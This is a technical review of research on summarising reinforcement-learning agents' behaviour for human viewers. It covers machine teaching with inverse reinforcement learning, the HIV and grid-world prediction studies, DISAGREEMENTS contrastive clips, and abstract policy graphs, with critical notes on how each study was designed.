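Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, analyze this mismatch by defining teaching risk, a measure of how much the true reward depends on features the learner cannot see. If the vector of reward weights has length 1 and some features are hidden, the risk is the length of the hidden part. For example, with a weight of 0.8 on a visible feature and 0.6 on a hidden one, the risk is 0.6. The higher the risk, the more reward the learner might lose even after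 matching everything it can see in the demonstrations.

In an example from Haug and colleagues, an agent moves along a row of five squares with rewards that rise from left to right. The best policy is to go to the right end and move back and forth between the last two squares. A learner that can tell only whether the agent is in the middle square cannot distinguish this policy from one that goes to the left end and moves between the two worst squares. More demonstrations of the best policy would not help, so Haug and colleagues propose also teaching the learner about the missing features. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2025) combine demonstrations with communication about the reward in *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*.

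Viewers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the agent uses a feature it doesn't, like the participants who thought that a color-following agent was heading for the center of the screen. The studies by Huang, Lee and their colleagues provide little evidence about either mistake, because their example-selection methods assumed that people knew the right features, and Lee and colleagues told participants what those features were.

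The agent must also be good at maximizing its reward. SCOT's guarantee assumes that the demonstrations contain no errors, and the experiments with the car and the grid games used optimal paths. Trained neural networks are rarely that reliable. A robot that fails to detect a patch of mud may walk through it even though the way around is only two steps longer, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that avoiding mud is worth at most two extra steps to the robot. But leaving such errors out of the summary would lead viewers to expect the robot to pursue its goal competently in situations where it fails.

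Developers could check for both problems before making a summary. They could estimate the weights from part of the agent's recorded behavior, using only features that viewers will know, and test how well those weights predict the rest. If the predictions are poor, even a viewer who reasons perfectly about rewards will often be wrong about what the agent does next.

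## The HIV treatment study: do people generalize as the method assumes?

Machine teaching chooses examples for a viewer who infers the agent's goals and then plans as the agent would. But a viewer might simply find the example most like the new situation and expect the same action. Lage and colleagues studied what happens when a program chooses examples for one kind of viewer but shows them to the other. They first ran simulations and then tested people, some of whom had to predict how an agent would treat patients with HIV.

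In symbols, they look for the set of examples T that achieves

max ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), with |T| = k.

Here k is the maximum number of states in the summary, and ρ measures how closely the agent's policy π* matches π̂(T, M), the policy that a viewer of the assumed type M would reconstruct from the summary T. If real viewers don't reconstruct policies as M assumes, the program may find a summary that works well for the assumed viewer but not for them.

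### Two simulated viewers

The goal model uses maximum-entropy IRL. It assigns each feature a reward weight, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, and adjusts the weights until that behavior would collect the features in about the same amounts as the examples do. It predicts an action in a new state by planning with these weights, which requires a model of what each action leads to. Lage and colleagues chose the examples for the goal model with SCOT, stopping it early or adding random examples to fit the budget.

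The similarity model uses imitation learning, which means predicting actions directly from states without inferring any reward. It is based on a theory in psychology that people classify new things by their resemblance to remembered examples. The model, called a Gaussian random field, links states in a network and gives each link a strength v according to how similar the two states are. Suppose the only question is whether the agent gives a drug. Shown states score 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and the score of every other state is the weighted average of its neighbors' scores:

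f(s) = Σ v(s, s′) f(s′) / Σ v(s, s′)

A score above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the agent will give the drug. With more than two actions, the model compares each one with all the others in the same way.

In an invented example, four patients form a chain in which each resembles only its immediate neighbors, and all the links are equally strong. The summary shows that the agent treats patient 1 and doesn't treat patient 4. Patient 2 then scores 2/3 and patient 3 scores 1/3, so the model predicts treatment for patient 2 only. Patient 1 affects patient 3's score even though the two have no direct link, because the known actions spread through the network.

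To choose examples for this model, the program tries adding each remaining state to the summary, recalculates all the predictions, and compares them with the agent's known actions. It keeps the state that leaves the fewest errors. If the agent treats patients 2 and 3, the program adds patient 3. Patient 2 then sits between two treated patients and scores 1, so no errors remain. Adding patient 2 instead would leave patient 3 undecided at 0.5. The program repeats this until the summary is full. Because it picks one state at a time, it may miss a better combination.

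### When the summary doesn't fit the simulated viewer

Lage and colleagues ran the simulations in three settings. The grid world had 81 tiles in five colors, worth between −100 and 100 points each. The Pac-Man maze was tiny, with one ghost and one pellet walled in on three sides. In the HIV simulator, a state was six blood measurements, and at each step the agent chose between giving either drug, both, or neither.

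Each model usually predicted the agent's actions much better from the summary designed for it. The table shows the share of actions predicted correctly in all states outside the summary, for the four summaries that the researchers later showed to people. They picked these four because the pattern was clear in them.

| Task | Summary chosen for | Similarity model | Goal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Similarity model | 89% | 44% |
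| HIV | Goal model | 76% | 91% |
| Grid world | Similarity model | 63% | 20% |
| Grid world | Goal model | 24% | 91% |

The similarity model did poorly in the grid world even with the right summary. It compared tiles by their own color and the colors next to them, which didn't capture the distance or direction to a valuable tile. In the HIV simulator and Pac-Man, the similarity model was on average the more accurate of the two models when each had its own kind of summary.

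There were two exceptions to the benefit of matching. In Pac-Man, the goal model did about as well with examples chosen for the similarity model as with its own. In the HIV simulator, the similarity model predicted many actions wrongly from one summary chosen for the goal model, but the policy it reconstructed earned nearly as much reward as the agent's, perhaps because different treatments led to similar results. A viewer who generalized this way would mispredict many of the agent's actions but still correctly judge how well its patients will do.

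A developer who doesn't know how viewers will reason could look for a summary that works for both models. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found that some summaries in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator worked fairly well even with the wrong model, but none in the grid world did. In the HIV simulator, for example, the similarity model did better with runs of two or three consecutive states than with runs of four.

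### What people predicted

The researchers left Pac-Man out of the human study because people already have expectations about it. They recruited 147 people online and gave each person one of the four summaries. In the HIV task, people saw each patient's measurements as a bar chart, with the names of the disease, drugs and measurements disguised. The similarity summary had twelve separate patient states, and the goal summary had four runs of three. In the grid world, people saw the whole map with arrows for the agent's moves.

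After three practice questions, participants predicted the agent's action in nine new states with the summary still on the screen. The table compares their accuracy with the two models' accuracy on the same states. Guessing would score 25% in the HIV task and 20% in the grid world.

| Task | Summary chosen for | Similarity model | Goal model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Similarity model | 67% | 33% | 45% |
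| HIV | Goal model | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid world | Similarity model | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid world | Goal model | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants wrote that they looked for similar charts, and only one described anything like inferring a goal. Participants did significantly better with the similarity summary (p < 0.001). These results are the study's best evidence that a program should choose examples to suit how people reason.

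The size of the benefit is harder to judge. With the wrong summary, the similarity model did 34 percentage points worse on these nine states, but only 13 points worse over all unshown states. The researchers picked the nine so that the agent would take each action equally often in the test, and this selection happened to exaggerate the mismatch. In ordinary use, people who match by similarity would probably lose less than the 12 points they lost here.

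The study also had no group that saw random examples. Three consecutive states of one patient are probably much alike, so the goal summary gave people fewer distinct cases to compare with. Any twelve varied patients might therefore have worked as well as the twelve the program chose. Because the study used only one summary of each type per task, we also can't tell how much the result depended on those particular examples.

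In the grid world, the choice of summary made no significant difference (p = 0.24), although the models' results suggested it would matter a great deal. People's strategies mattered more. The 20 participants who described inferring a goal averaged 66%, while the 11 who described matching by similarity averaged 27% (p < 0.001).

Even among the 20 people who inferred a goal, there was no difference between the two summaries. Eight of them had seen the similarity summary, from which the goal model got only 22% right. Their written answers may explain this. Many had noticed that the agent stopped on blue tiles and guessed that it took the shortest route to one. A person can get that idea from a few separate arrows and stop signs, but the goal model has no built-in assumption that one color will be the destination.

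Teaching people to look for goals might help them less than the gap between 66% and 27% suggests. Participants described their strategies after making their predictions, and those who happened to spot the blue tiles could both predict well and describe a goal. Someone who looked for a goal and failed to find one might have given up and copied nearby arrows.

### The right kind of reasoning with the wrong features

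Participants were much less accurate than the models the summaries were designed for, even in the HIV task, where most of them used roughly the same approach as the similarity model. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may have been unable to calculate as well as the models and may have compared states by different features. For example, some participants in the HIV task compared the overall shapes of the charts instead of the heights of the bars.

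The difference in features is clearer in the grid world. Of the 14 written answers labeled as similarity matching, only about half were mainly about tiles of the same color. In the rest, participants followed nearby arrows or the direction most arrows pointed. The agent moved only according to color, so it could easily move in opposite directions on neighboring tiles. One participant tried to avoid crossing the agent's existing paths, and others used position on the screen, including some who thought the agent was heading for the center.

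These habits may also have improved people's scores. With a summary made for the wrong model, the simulated viewers got only 11% to 22% of the grid-world test right, and people did better than that. A tile next to a known route often does lead the same way, so a viewer can get several predictions right by assuming it does, but that assumption will fail on a different map. The study used the same map for the examples and the test, so its results couldn't show this failure.

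### Reading a strategy from a written answer

The evidence about participants' strategies comes from a single question at the end, which asked how they had decided. One researcher labeled the answers and another checked the labels, which is weaker than having two people label them independently. In the grid world, 58% of answers were too vague to label.

The published answers show that some of the labels are uncertain. A participant who went by the surrounding arrows counts as matching by similarity, but one who looked at what the agent did in the squares around the tile counts as having no clear strategy. Another, who looked at which colors the agent preferred to move toward, also counts as having no clear strategy, although that sounds like inferring a goal. One participant began by copying the examples and later ranked the colors, so no single label fits. The counts are also inconsistent,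 since 14 answers have a similarity label but the score comparison includes only 11 people.

The type of summary may also have influenced people's strategy. Ten of those 14 answers came from people who saw separate states, and four from people who saw continuous paths. The numbers are too small to be sure, but a path with a beginning and an end could easily make people think about a destination. If so, the format of the examples partly determines how viewers reason, so a developer can influence the viewer model as well as try to guess it.

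Participants' predictions would be better evidence than their written explanations. When the two models predict different actions for the agent in a state, a participant's prediction for that state supports one of them. With only nine predictions per person, this would be a rough test, but it would include people who couldn't put their strategy into words.

Two coders sorted all 363 explanations that people wrote during Narayan's lessons into five categories. They agreed on 78% of the 72 explanations that both coded, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.63). Fifteen people reasoned mainly about rewards, four mostly restated the task, three mostly wrote about how confident or confused they were, and two mostly copied earlier examples. One person fit none of these groups. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted best.

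Narayan takes this as support for modeling viewers with IRL. It does support that for these grid games, but the lessons taught one trade-off between rewards at a time, which must have encouraged people to think about trade-offs. The HIV task had no such lessons, and only one of 72 people reasoned that way.

### Why the task might change the strategy

Lage and colleagues expected goal inference to be harder in the HIV task because people didn't know how the drugs would change the measurements. Anyone can see where an arrow leads in the grid world, but in the HIV task, even a viewer who guesses that the agent's goal is to lower the blue bar can't predict its choice without knowing which drug lowers the bar.

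Research on how people learn by watching others fits this explanation. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* found in an experiment that people inferred what the person they watched valued instead of just imitating. Caltech's *Watch and Learn* reports that people used both strategies and preferred imitation when inferring a goal was unreliable or too uncertain. The HIV participants may have matched charts for the same reason. However, the HIV study's two tasks also differed in familiarity and in how the examples looked, so we can't tell from it which difference mattered.

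### Finding out what each viewer believes

Since people reason differently even within one task, Lage and colleagues recommend involving them in the choice of examples. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, do this with quizzes. Their program starts with a list of complete policies that a viewer might expect. For a rescue robot, these are the 24 possible orders in which it could put out a fire, clear debris, deliver a first-aid kit and collect medicine. The program asks the viewer what the robot will do in the states that best distinguish these policies, and uses the answers to update the probability of each one. It then shows the examples that should most increase the viewer's belief in the true policy. To allow for misunderstanding, it first assumes a 50% chance that the viewer will understand an example correctly, then replaces this with the viewer's share of correct answers.

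Qian and colleagues tested the program on 30 students, who learned a robot's behavior and then heard that a software update might have changed it. Half saw personalized examples of the new behavior, half saw standard ones, and both groups took quizzes. When asked to rank the robot's goals, the personalized group scored 88% and the standard group 77% in the rescue task. In a task where the robot had to find a charging station, the scores were 86% and 71%. Qian and colleagues call this improvement significant but report no statistical test.

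The program was much worse at estimating what people believed. In a preliminary study, 33 people read a description of the robot's goals and then answered 12 questions. In the rescue task, the program identified the policy they had read about for 12 people and picked a nearly identical one for another seven. In the charging task, it identified the policy for only two people and picked a nearly identical one for another 12. The program did poorly partly because people's answers often didn't fit the description. In the charging task, they got only about half of the questions right.

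Using a list of policies removes the need to assume that viewers think about rewards, but the program still assumes that they draw conclusions about the whole policy from each example. If the rescue robot heads for the hospital before the fire, the program lowers the probability of every priority order that puts the fire first. A viewer who matches by similarity would change their predictions only for similar scenes. The list also has to include the policy the viewer believes the robot follows. A viewer might believe that the robot heads for the center of the screen, which nobody would think to put on the list.

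Other adaptive methods depend more directly on IRL. The closed-loop program by Lee and colleagues resets its sample of possible beliefs if a viewer's answers contradict nearly all of them, but each new belief is still a set of reward weights. A method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also chooses examples based on what the viewer currently believes about the agent's reward. If a viewer just copies the nearest example, such programs could keep trying to correct beliefs about the reward that the viewer never held. Answers that repeatedly contradict the sampled beliefs would be a good reason to try the similarity model instead.

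## DISAGREEMENTS: showing where two agents part ways

Summaries made separately for two agents are hard to compare. They may look alike even if the agents are very different, or they may show situations with nothing in common. For example, if someone choosing between two self-driving cars sees one join a highway and the other park, they don't know how either car would have handled the other's situation.

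Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir designed the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm in *I Don't Think So* to compare two agents. It puts both agents in the same situations, finds those where they choose different actions, and shows what happens after each choice.

### Splitting one game into two

A state s is a disagreement state if the two policies choose different actions in it:

π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)

DISAGREEMENTS compares two agents only in the states that come up while one of them, the Leader, controls the game. The other agent, the Disagreer, only reports what it would do in those states.

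1. At each step, the program asks both agents for an action. If they agree, the game simply continues.
2. If they disagree, the program saves the state and lets the Disagreer play alone for h steps.
3. The program then restores the saved state, and the Leader carries on from there. The Leader's next h steps are the other half of the comparison.
4. After ten games, the program scores every pair of paths and picks the five highest-scoring pairs that aren't too similar.

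In their experiments, Amitai and Amir set h to 5 for the game Frogger and 10 for a highway simulator. Each clip shows both agents at once. To keep the five clips varied, the program rejects pairs that begin or end in the same state as one already chosen, or that share more than a few states with it. It also rejects pairs in which the agents are back in the same state by the second-to-last step.

The method needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, so it can't work from recordings of a real car. It also makes both agents always take their highest-valued action, because otherwise some disagreements would be due to chance.

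The Leader determines which situations come up, so the program runs everything again with the roles reversed, which can change the summary a great deal. For example, Sequeira and Gervasio's fear-water agent never entered the river. With that agent as Leader, the summary could not show any disagreements on the river's logs. With a better agent as Leader, the program would also check what the fear-water agent would do in the middle of the river, where its choice might be almost arbitrary because it has so little experience there. A clip of it drowning would show a real weakness, but one that would never appear in its own games.

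### Comparing values on different scales

To rank the disagreements, the program needs to know how much each one matters. The agents' Q-values can't answer this directly, because one agent's might run from 0 to 10 and the other's from 0 to 1,000. Amitai and Amir therefore rescale each agent's Q-values so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

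An agent's value for a state is its highest Q′ there, and V(s) is the sum of both agents' values. If the Leader is in state s_L after h steps and the Disagreer is in s_D, the disagreement scores

|V(s_L) − V(s_D)|.

The score is high when both agents consider one of the two end states good and the other bad.

In an invented example, two Frogger agents, A and B, disagree in three states. On an empty stretch of road, A hops right and then up, while B hops up and then right. They reach the same square after two steps and act identically from then on. On a long log, both alternate between hopping left and right, but A starts with left and B with right, and they finish two squares apart. In front of a car, A hops up to safety, but B hops left and gets hit. Both then keep hopping up, though B has to start again from the bottom.

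| Where they disagree | Different actions in five steps | A's end state (A's value + B's value) | B's end state (A's value + B's value) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 2 | 0.75 + 0.72 = 1.47 | 0.75 + 0.72 = 1.47 | 0 |
| Log | 5 | 0.70 + 0.68 = 1.38 | 0.71 + 0.70 = 1.41 | 0.03 |
| In front of a car | 1 | 0.66 + 0.60 = 1.26 | 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64 | 0.62 |

Ranking disagreements by the number of differing actions would put the log first and the car last. Ranking them by outcome reverses the order, so the viewer sees the disagreement that led to a lost life. Scoring only the moment when the agents split could also fail, because each agent may rate the other's action as a clear mistake even when the choice has little effect. In Amitai and Amir's example, two cars overtake the same vehicle on different sides and then meet again with no lasting effect.

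A single extreme Q-value can distort the rescaling. Suppose an agent's Q-values run from 0 to 10, and it rates the two end states at 6 and 2. After rescaling, the difference is 0.4. If the agent also has a Q-value of −90 for an action it has hardly ever tried, the difference shrinks to 0.04, and the ranking then depends almost entirely on the other agent's ratings.

Adding the two agents' values can also cancel out differences in their preferences. Suppose a cautious car ends up behind a truck and a fast one ends up in front of it. Each car's value function gives 0.9 to its own position and 0.5 to the other's. Both end states then total 1.4, so the score is zero, even though a buyer may care about exactly this difference. The score is more useful for judging which agent is better than for showing how they differ.

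### Which agent is better, and what does each one want?

Amitai and Amir tested the two questions separately, with HIGHLIGHTS clips of each agent as the baseline. In the first experiment, 74 people tried to pick the better player in each of three pairs of Frogger agents. An expert agent scored 110,000 on average, an agent that saw fewer of the oncoming cars scored 55,000, and one with half the training scored 50,000. Each person saw only one kind of summary.

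For all three pairs, people chose correctly significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS. The 2021 version of *I Don't Think So* reports effect sizes that, for right-or-wrong answers, equal the difference in accuracy between the two groups. The difference was about 49 percentage points for both pairs that included the expert (p < 0.001) and 24 points for the other pair (p = 0.018). Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, at most about 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group can have recognized the expert, even though the expert scored twice as much as the other two agents. Some people in that group wrote that the expert seemed indecisive, probably because one of its clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

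Part of the gap may come from the display. The DISAGREEMENTS group saw both agents on the same screen, while the HIGHLIGHTS group saw a separate video of each, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing better moments from that of showing the agents together. A third group that watched both agents start from randomly chosen states would have helped. The answer key for the closest pair is also uncertain, because a difference of 5,000 points between averages of ten games could easily be luck.

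The second experiment asked 45 people to judge what highway-driving agents prioritized. One agent was rewarded for speed and a clear lane ahead, another for distance from all nearby cars, and the third for speed and driving in the rightmost lane. Participants saw both HIGHLIGHTS and DISAGREEMENTS summaries and answered questions such as which of two agents prioritized distance more. They did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS for one pair (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping agent all happened to show it in the rightmost lane. On one question about the other pair, they did somewhat worse with DISAGREEMENTS (p = 0.187), because its clips showed the clear-lane agent driving fast with no cars ahead, which made it seem to prioritize distance less than it did.

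Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for conveying behavior. That conclusion is generous, because the study was small and each method's wins were partly accidental. The canceling effect may also have hurt DISAGREEMENTS here, because these agents had different goals.

Neither experiment found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction. In the Frogger study, people who used DISAGREEMENTS did far better but were not noticeably more confident in their answers than people who did little better than guessing.

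### What two agents have in common

A contrastive summary leaves out everything the agents share, including their faults. If two cars both fail to notice cyclists at night, they choose the same action in those situations, so there is no disagreement to show. A viewer can conclude that one car handled certain situations better, but not that it is safe. This matters most when the agents have similar origins, such as two versions of the same product. Even when the agents act differently, the score can miss a danger that neither recognizes, since both may rate the end states as equally good.

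The summary also doesn't show how often the agents disagree. It can contain five clips whether the program found five disagreements or five thousand, and a viewer who sees the agents disagree in every clip may think they rarely agree.

A description of how two agents differ helps someone predict what an agent will do only if they already know the behavior it leaves out. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with 51 people who first memorized a simple rule for moving through a maze. They then used small decision trees to predict another player's moves. A complete tree gave an action for every case, while a contrastive tree gave an action only where the player departed from the memorized rule.

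| Size of complete tree | Size of contrastive tree | Accuracy with complete tree | Accuracy with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% |

None of these differences was significant, but people answered significantly faster with the complete tree in the last two rows and found it significantly easier in the first and third. The contrastive tree was never significantly better on any measure, even when it was much smaller. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping the memorized rule in mind took extra effort. Their result applies only indirectly to clips, but viewers of DISAGREEMENTS are in a harder position because nobody has taught them the agents' shared behavior.

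People may also want more than the differences. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people chose between sample explanations of an agent's behavior, some of which covered only the contrast with the second-best action or policy. They preferred explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The study did not test whether those explanations helped them understand the agent.

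### Separating skill from preference

A viewer who sees two cars part ways may assume that one of them made a mistake, when they may just have different priorities. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to separate the two. They collect disagreements in the same way as DISAGREEMENTS, but count one as a difference in preference only if it meets three conditions:

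- On average, the agents are confident in their own choices.
- They rate the state where they split about equally.
- After ten more steps, each is about as satisfied with its own end state as the other is with its own.

The last condition retains the example with the cars on either side of the truck, which DISAGREEMENTS would score at zero. If the agents' ratings of their own outcomes differ widely, the program classifies the disagreement as a difference in ability instead.

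Gajcin and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars that had to merge into a lane next to another car. They compared a safety-focused car with cars whose rewards gave increasing weight to progress, and also compared cars trained with the same reward. The table shows how many disagreements the program found in 1,000 episodes.

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the safe car | Of these, differences in preference | Disagreements between two cars with the same reward | Of these, differences in preference |
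|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 1,843 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 2,000 | 0 |

The total number of disagreements was almost useless as a measure of how different two cars were. Two cars with identical rewards and training time disagreed 2,910 times, more often than the safe car and the most aggressive one did. The filtered counts made more sense. The car with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, as the safe one did, while those with higher weights merged in front. So a developer adding frequency to a DISAGREEMENTS summary should report how often the agents' disagreements had important consequences, not just how often their actions differed.

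The filter depends on hand-set thresholds, and its test of confidence may be weak. If the formula uses the agents' original Q-values, as it appears to, an agent passes when its highest-valued action is worth just 2.8 points more than four alternatives of equal value to each other, while a successful merge earns 1,000 points. The final explanations are also hard to use. One says that the safe car prefers a larger steering angle and smaller values for its heading, speed and two coordinates. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people could work out from this that the car prefers to merge from behind.

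### Searching for situations that drive agents apart

DISAGREEMENTS finds only disagreements in states that the Leader reaches while playing. It also assumes that agents choose from a short list of actions. Two robots that can steer at any angle will almost never choose exactly the same angle, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement.

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) deals with both problems by searching for situations in which two robots behave as differently as possible. Each robot has its own copy of a simulated crowd, and a search program makes the people in it act the same way in both copies. At each step, the program earns a reward equal to the squared distance between the robots' actions. When a robot reaches an end state, the program also earns a reward for the squared distance between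 the robots' final states. The second reward is necessary because two robots could take different actions at each step but never get far apart, like the frogs on the log, if they swerved left and right in opposite order.

Forty people compared three versions of a robot, each saved at a different point in its training. The robot had to cross a crowd of ten. People picked the better of two versions in 114 of 120 judgments (95%) when they saw clips from the search, and in 65 of 120 (54%) when they saw clips of randomly moving crowds. They ranked all three correctly 65% of the time with the search and 30% without it, compared with 17% by guessing.

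These results are impressive, although random crowds are an easy baseline to beat and Du and colleagues did not compare their method with DISAGREEMENTS. The search also gives viewers even less idea of what is normal, because it may arrange ten people in a way that would almost never occur on a real street. It rewards distance between the robots rather than how well they perform, so it could pick a freak situation in which the better robot fails and the worse one succeeds.

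### Comparing patterns of movement

Instead of showing individual moments, a program can compare the agents' overall patterns of movement. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, divide the state space into a few regions and calculate how often each policy moves from one region to another. They place the boundaries to maximize the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

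H(Σᵢ ρᵢJᵢ) − Σᵢ ρᵢH(Jᵢ),

where Jᵢ is the distribution of policy i's moves between regions, ρᵢ is the weight given to that policy, and H is entropy. The divergence measures how much a single move reveals about which policy made it. It is zero if all the policies move between regions in the same way, so boundaries appear where behavior differs. A penalty for each extra region keeps the number small.

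Bewley and colleagues used this to compare an agent with earlier versions of itself over 750 episodes of training in a maze. The program chose twelve regions and divided the training into ten periods. Two of the first three boundaries it drew between regions fell exactly along the maze's two walls, because getting past them was a large part of what the agent had to learn. The results also showed that, for a while in the middle of training, the agent often got stuck under the upper wall. A reel of clips would probably not convey this, because it is a change in how often the agent got stuck. However, Bewley and colleagues had no participants and interpreted the diagrams themselves.

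### Did the update help?

People often need to compare an updated agent with its earlier version, because an update can make the agent worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with an agent that collected colored balls on a grid. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step.

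In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed an update, which was the policy from a small ready-made set that agreed most with all their corrections so far. Participants knew that updates could make the agent better or worse. All but the control group saw the old and new versions side by side and decided which to keep. The final analysis included 280 people.

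| Group | What people saw | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Only a notice, with the update adopted automatically | 69 |
| Same | Both versions on the board where they had given feedback | 62 |
| Random | Both versions on a random board | 76 |
| Salient contrast | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

Solomon and colleagues checked people's choices against the two versions' average scores on 18 boards. The salient-contrast group chose the better version significantly more often than the group that saw the same board (p = 0.003) and the other two groups (p < 0.0001). The difference was largest when an update had made the agent worse. In those cases, the salient-contrast group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group (p = 0.0002).

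The same-board group was best at judging whether the agent had improved on that particular board. They correctly recognized 89.8% of improvements, compared with 77.7% for the salient-contrast group. They went wrong by generalizing from the board where they had given feedback. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the feedback board, but only 65% improved its average. Demonstrations on the feedback board therefore tend to make updates look better than they are.

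Better choices led to better final agents, which scored 9.77 on average in the salient-contrast group, 9.02 in the random group and 8.11 in the control group. Participants then decided whether to play for a bonus themselves or let their agent play. The salient-contrast group was the only one in which participants who relied on their agent had significantly better agents than those who did not. More people relied on their agent in this group than in the others, but the difference was clearly significant only against the random group (p = 0.02).

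Satisfaction was again a poor measure of how useful the demonstrations were. The three groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them, and the same-board group agreed most strongly that the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent.

The statistical tests treat each person's choices in different rounds as independent, so the p-values are probably too small. The effect on harmful updates is large enough that this may not matter much. A more serious limitation is that the system used the true scores to pick the most revealing board. A system with that information could show people which version is better directly. In practice, the developer often doesn't know exactly what the user wants, and the board with the largest difference by the developer's measure may not be the one that matters to the user.

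The board with the largest difference can also mislead people about which agent is better overall. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the last. It is better on average, but the demonstration will show the loss. Someone who cares about the average should keep the update, while someone who cares about the worst case may be right to reject it. To decide, they need to see the score changes on all 18 boards as well as the demonstration.

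## Abstract policy graphs: grouping states into a map of behavior

An abstract policy graph is a diagram of how an agent moves between a small number of groups of similar states. Each node is a group, and the number on each arrow is the probability that the agent goes from one group to another. The graph includes every recorded state, whereas a reel of clips leaves out most of what the agent did. Bewley and colleagues used such graphs to compare policies, but they can also summarize a single policy.

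### Mapping the inside of an Atari agent

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, made an early map of this kind for agents that had learned Atari games from the screen. They recorded 120,000 game states and the activity of the 512 units in the network's last hidden layer for each state. They then used an algorithm called t-SNE to plot each state as a point, placing states close together if they produced similar activity. They colored the points by features such as the position of the ball, and looked at sample screens to work out what the states in each cluster had in common.

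In Breakout, three clusters contained the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until it finished the tunnel. In Seaquest, a submarine has to shoot enemies, collect divers and come up for oxygen, and earns a large bonus for bringing up six divers. The map showed that the agent never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers. A few clips could not have established this, because they show only part of the agent's behavior.

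Interpreting the clusters by hand took a lot of work and knowledge of each game, so Zahavy and colleagues also automated the process. Their program assigned each state to one of 15 to 25 clusters, based partly on the states just before and after it. It then counted how often the agent moved from one cluster to another and drew these moves as arrows in a diagram. To keep the diagram readable, the program left out moves with a probability below 10%, so the diagram would not show a fatal mistake that an agent made on 5% of its exits from a cluster.

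To test whether the diagrams contained useful information, the researchers built them from 100 games and then followed 60 new ones. They stopped a game when the agent's movements between clusters began to look more like those in the worst earlier games than those in the best. The games they never stopped had a higher average reward than the full set, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pac-Man, so the movements did give some warning of poor performance. The experiment doesn't show that a person who took over would have done better, and nobody tested whether people could understand the diagrams.

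### How the program forms groups and arrows

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced the term "abstract policy graph" and a method that groups states automatically. The method needs the agent's policy, the agent's estimate of each state's value, a description of each state as a list of yes-or-no features, and a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

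1. Discard any transition in which the current policy would choose a different action, since it may come from an earlier stage of training.
2. Group the remaining transitions by action.
3. In each group, calculate how strongly each feature affects the value of the state.
4. Find the feature with the strongest effect in any group, and split that group into states that have the feature and states that don't. Repeat until no effect is above a threshold ε.
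5. For each group, count the share of its transitions that lead to each of the other groups. These shares are the probabilities on the arrows.

The effect of a feature in step 3 is

I = |v₁ − v₀| √(p₁p₀),

where v₁ is the average value of the states that have the feature, v₀ is the average value of those that don't, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the group that they make up.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated factory in which an agent makes parts, combines them into a product and loses a point for nearly every step. Suppose that, among the states in which the agent decides to make part 3, the average value is −2 if it already has part 4 and −6 if it doesn't. If it has part 4 in half of these states, the effect is 4 × 0.5 = 2. This is above their threshold of 1, so the program splits the group. But if it has part 4 in only one state out of a hundred, the effect is about 0.4,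 and the program doesn't split the group. The program can therefore miss a rare condition that makes a large difference to the value. The graph would still give the right action for the rare state, because every state in the group has the same action, but it could be wrong about what happens afterwards.

The computing time grows at worst as |F|² × n, where |F| is the number of features and n is the number of transitions. A transition can be split on each feature only once, so it goes through at most |F| splits, and the program has to check all |F| features again after each split.

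The factories ranged from 32 states to more than a billion, but the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of features. Each group had an exact description. In one factory, for example, the agent made the final product whenever it had parts 2 and 3. Even when the recordings covered only 10% of the states, the graph was correct more than 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered. However, the policies were exact solutions to a neatly structured problem, and those of trained neural networks are usually messier.

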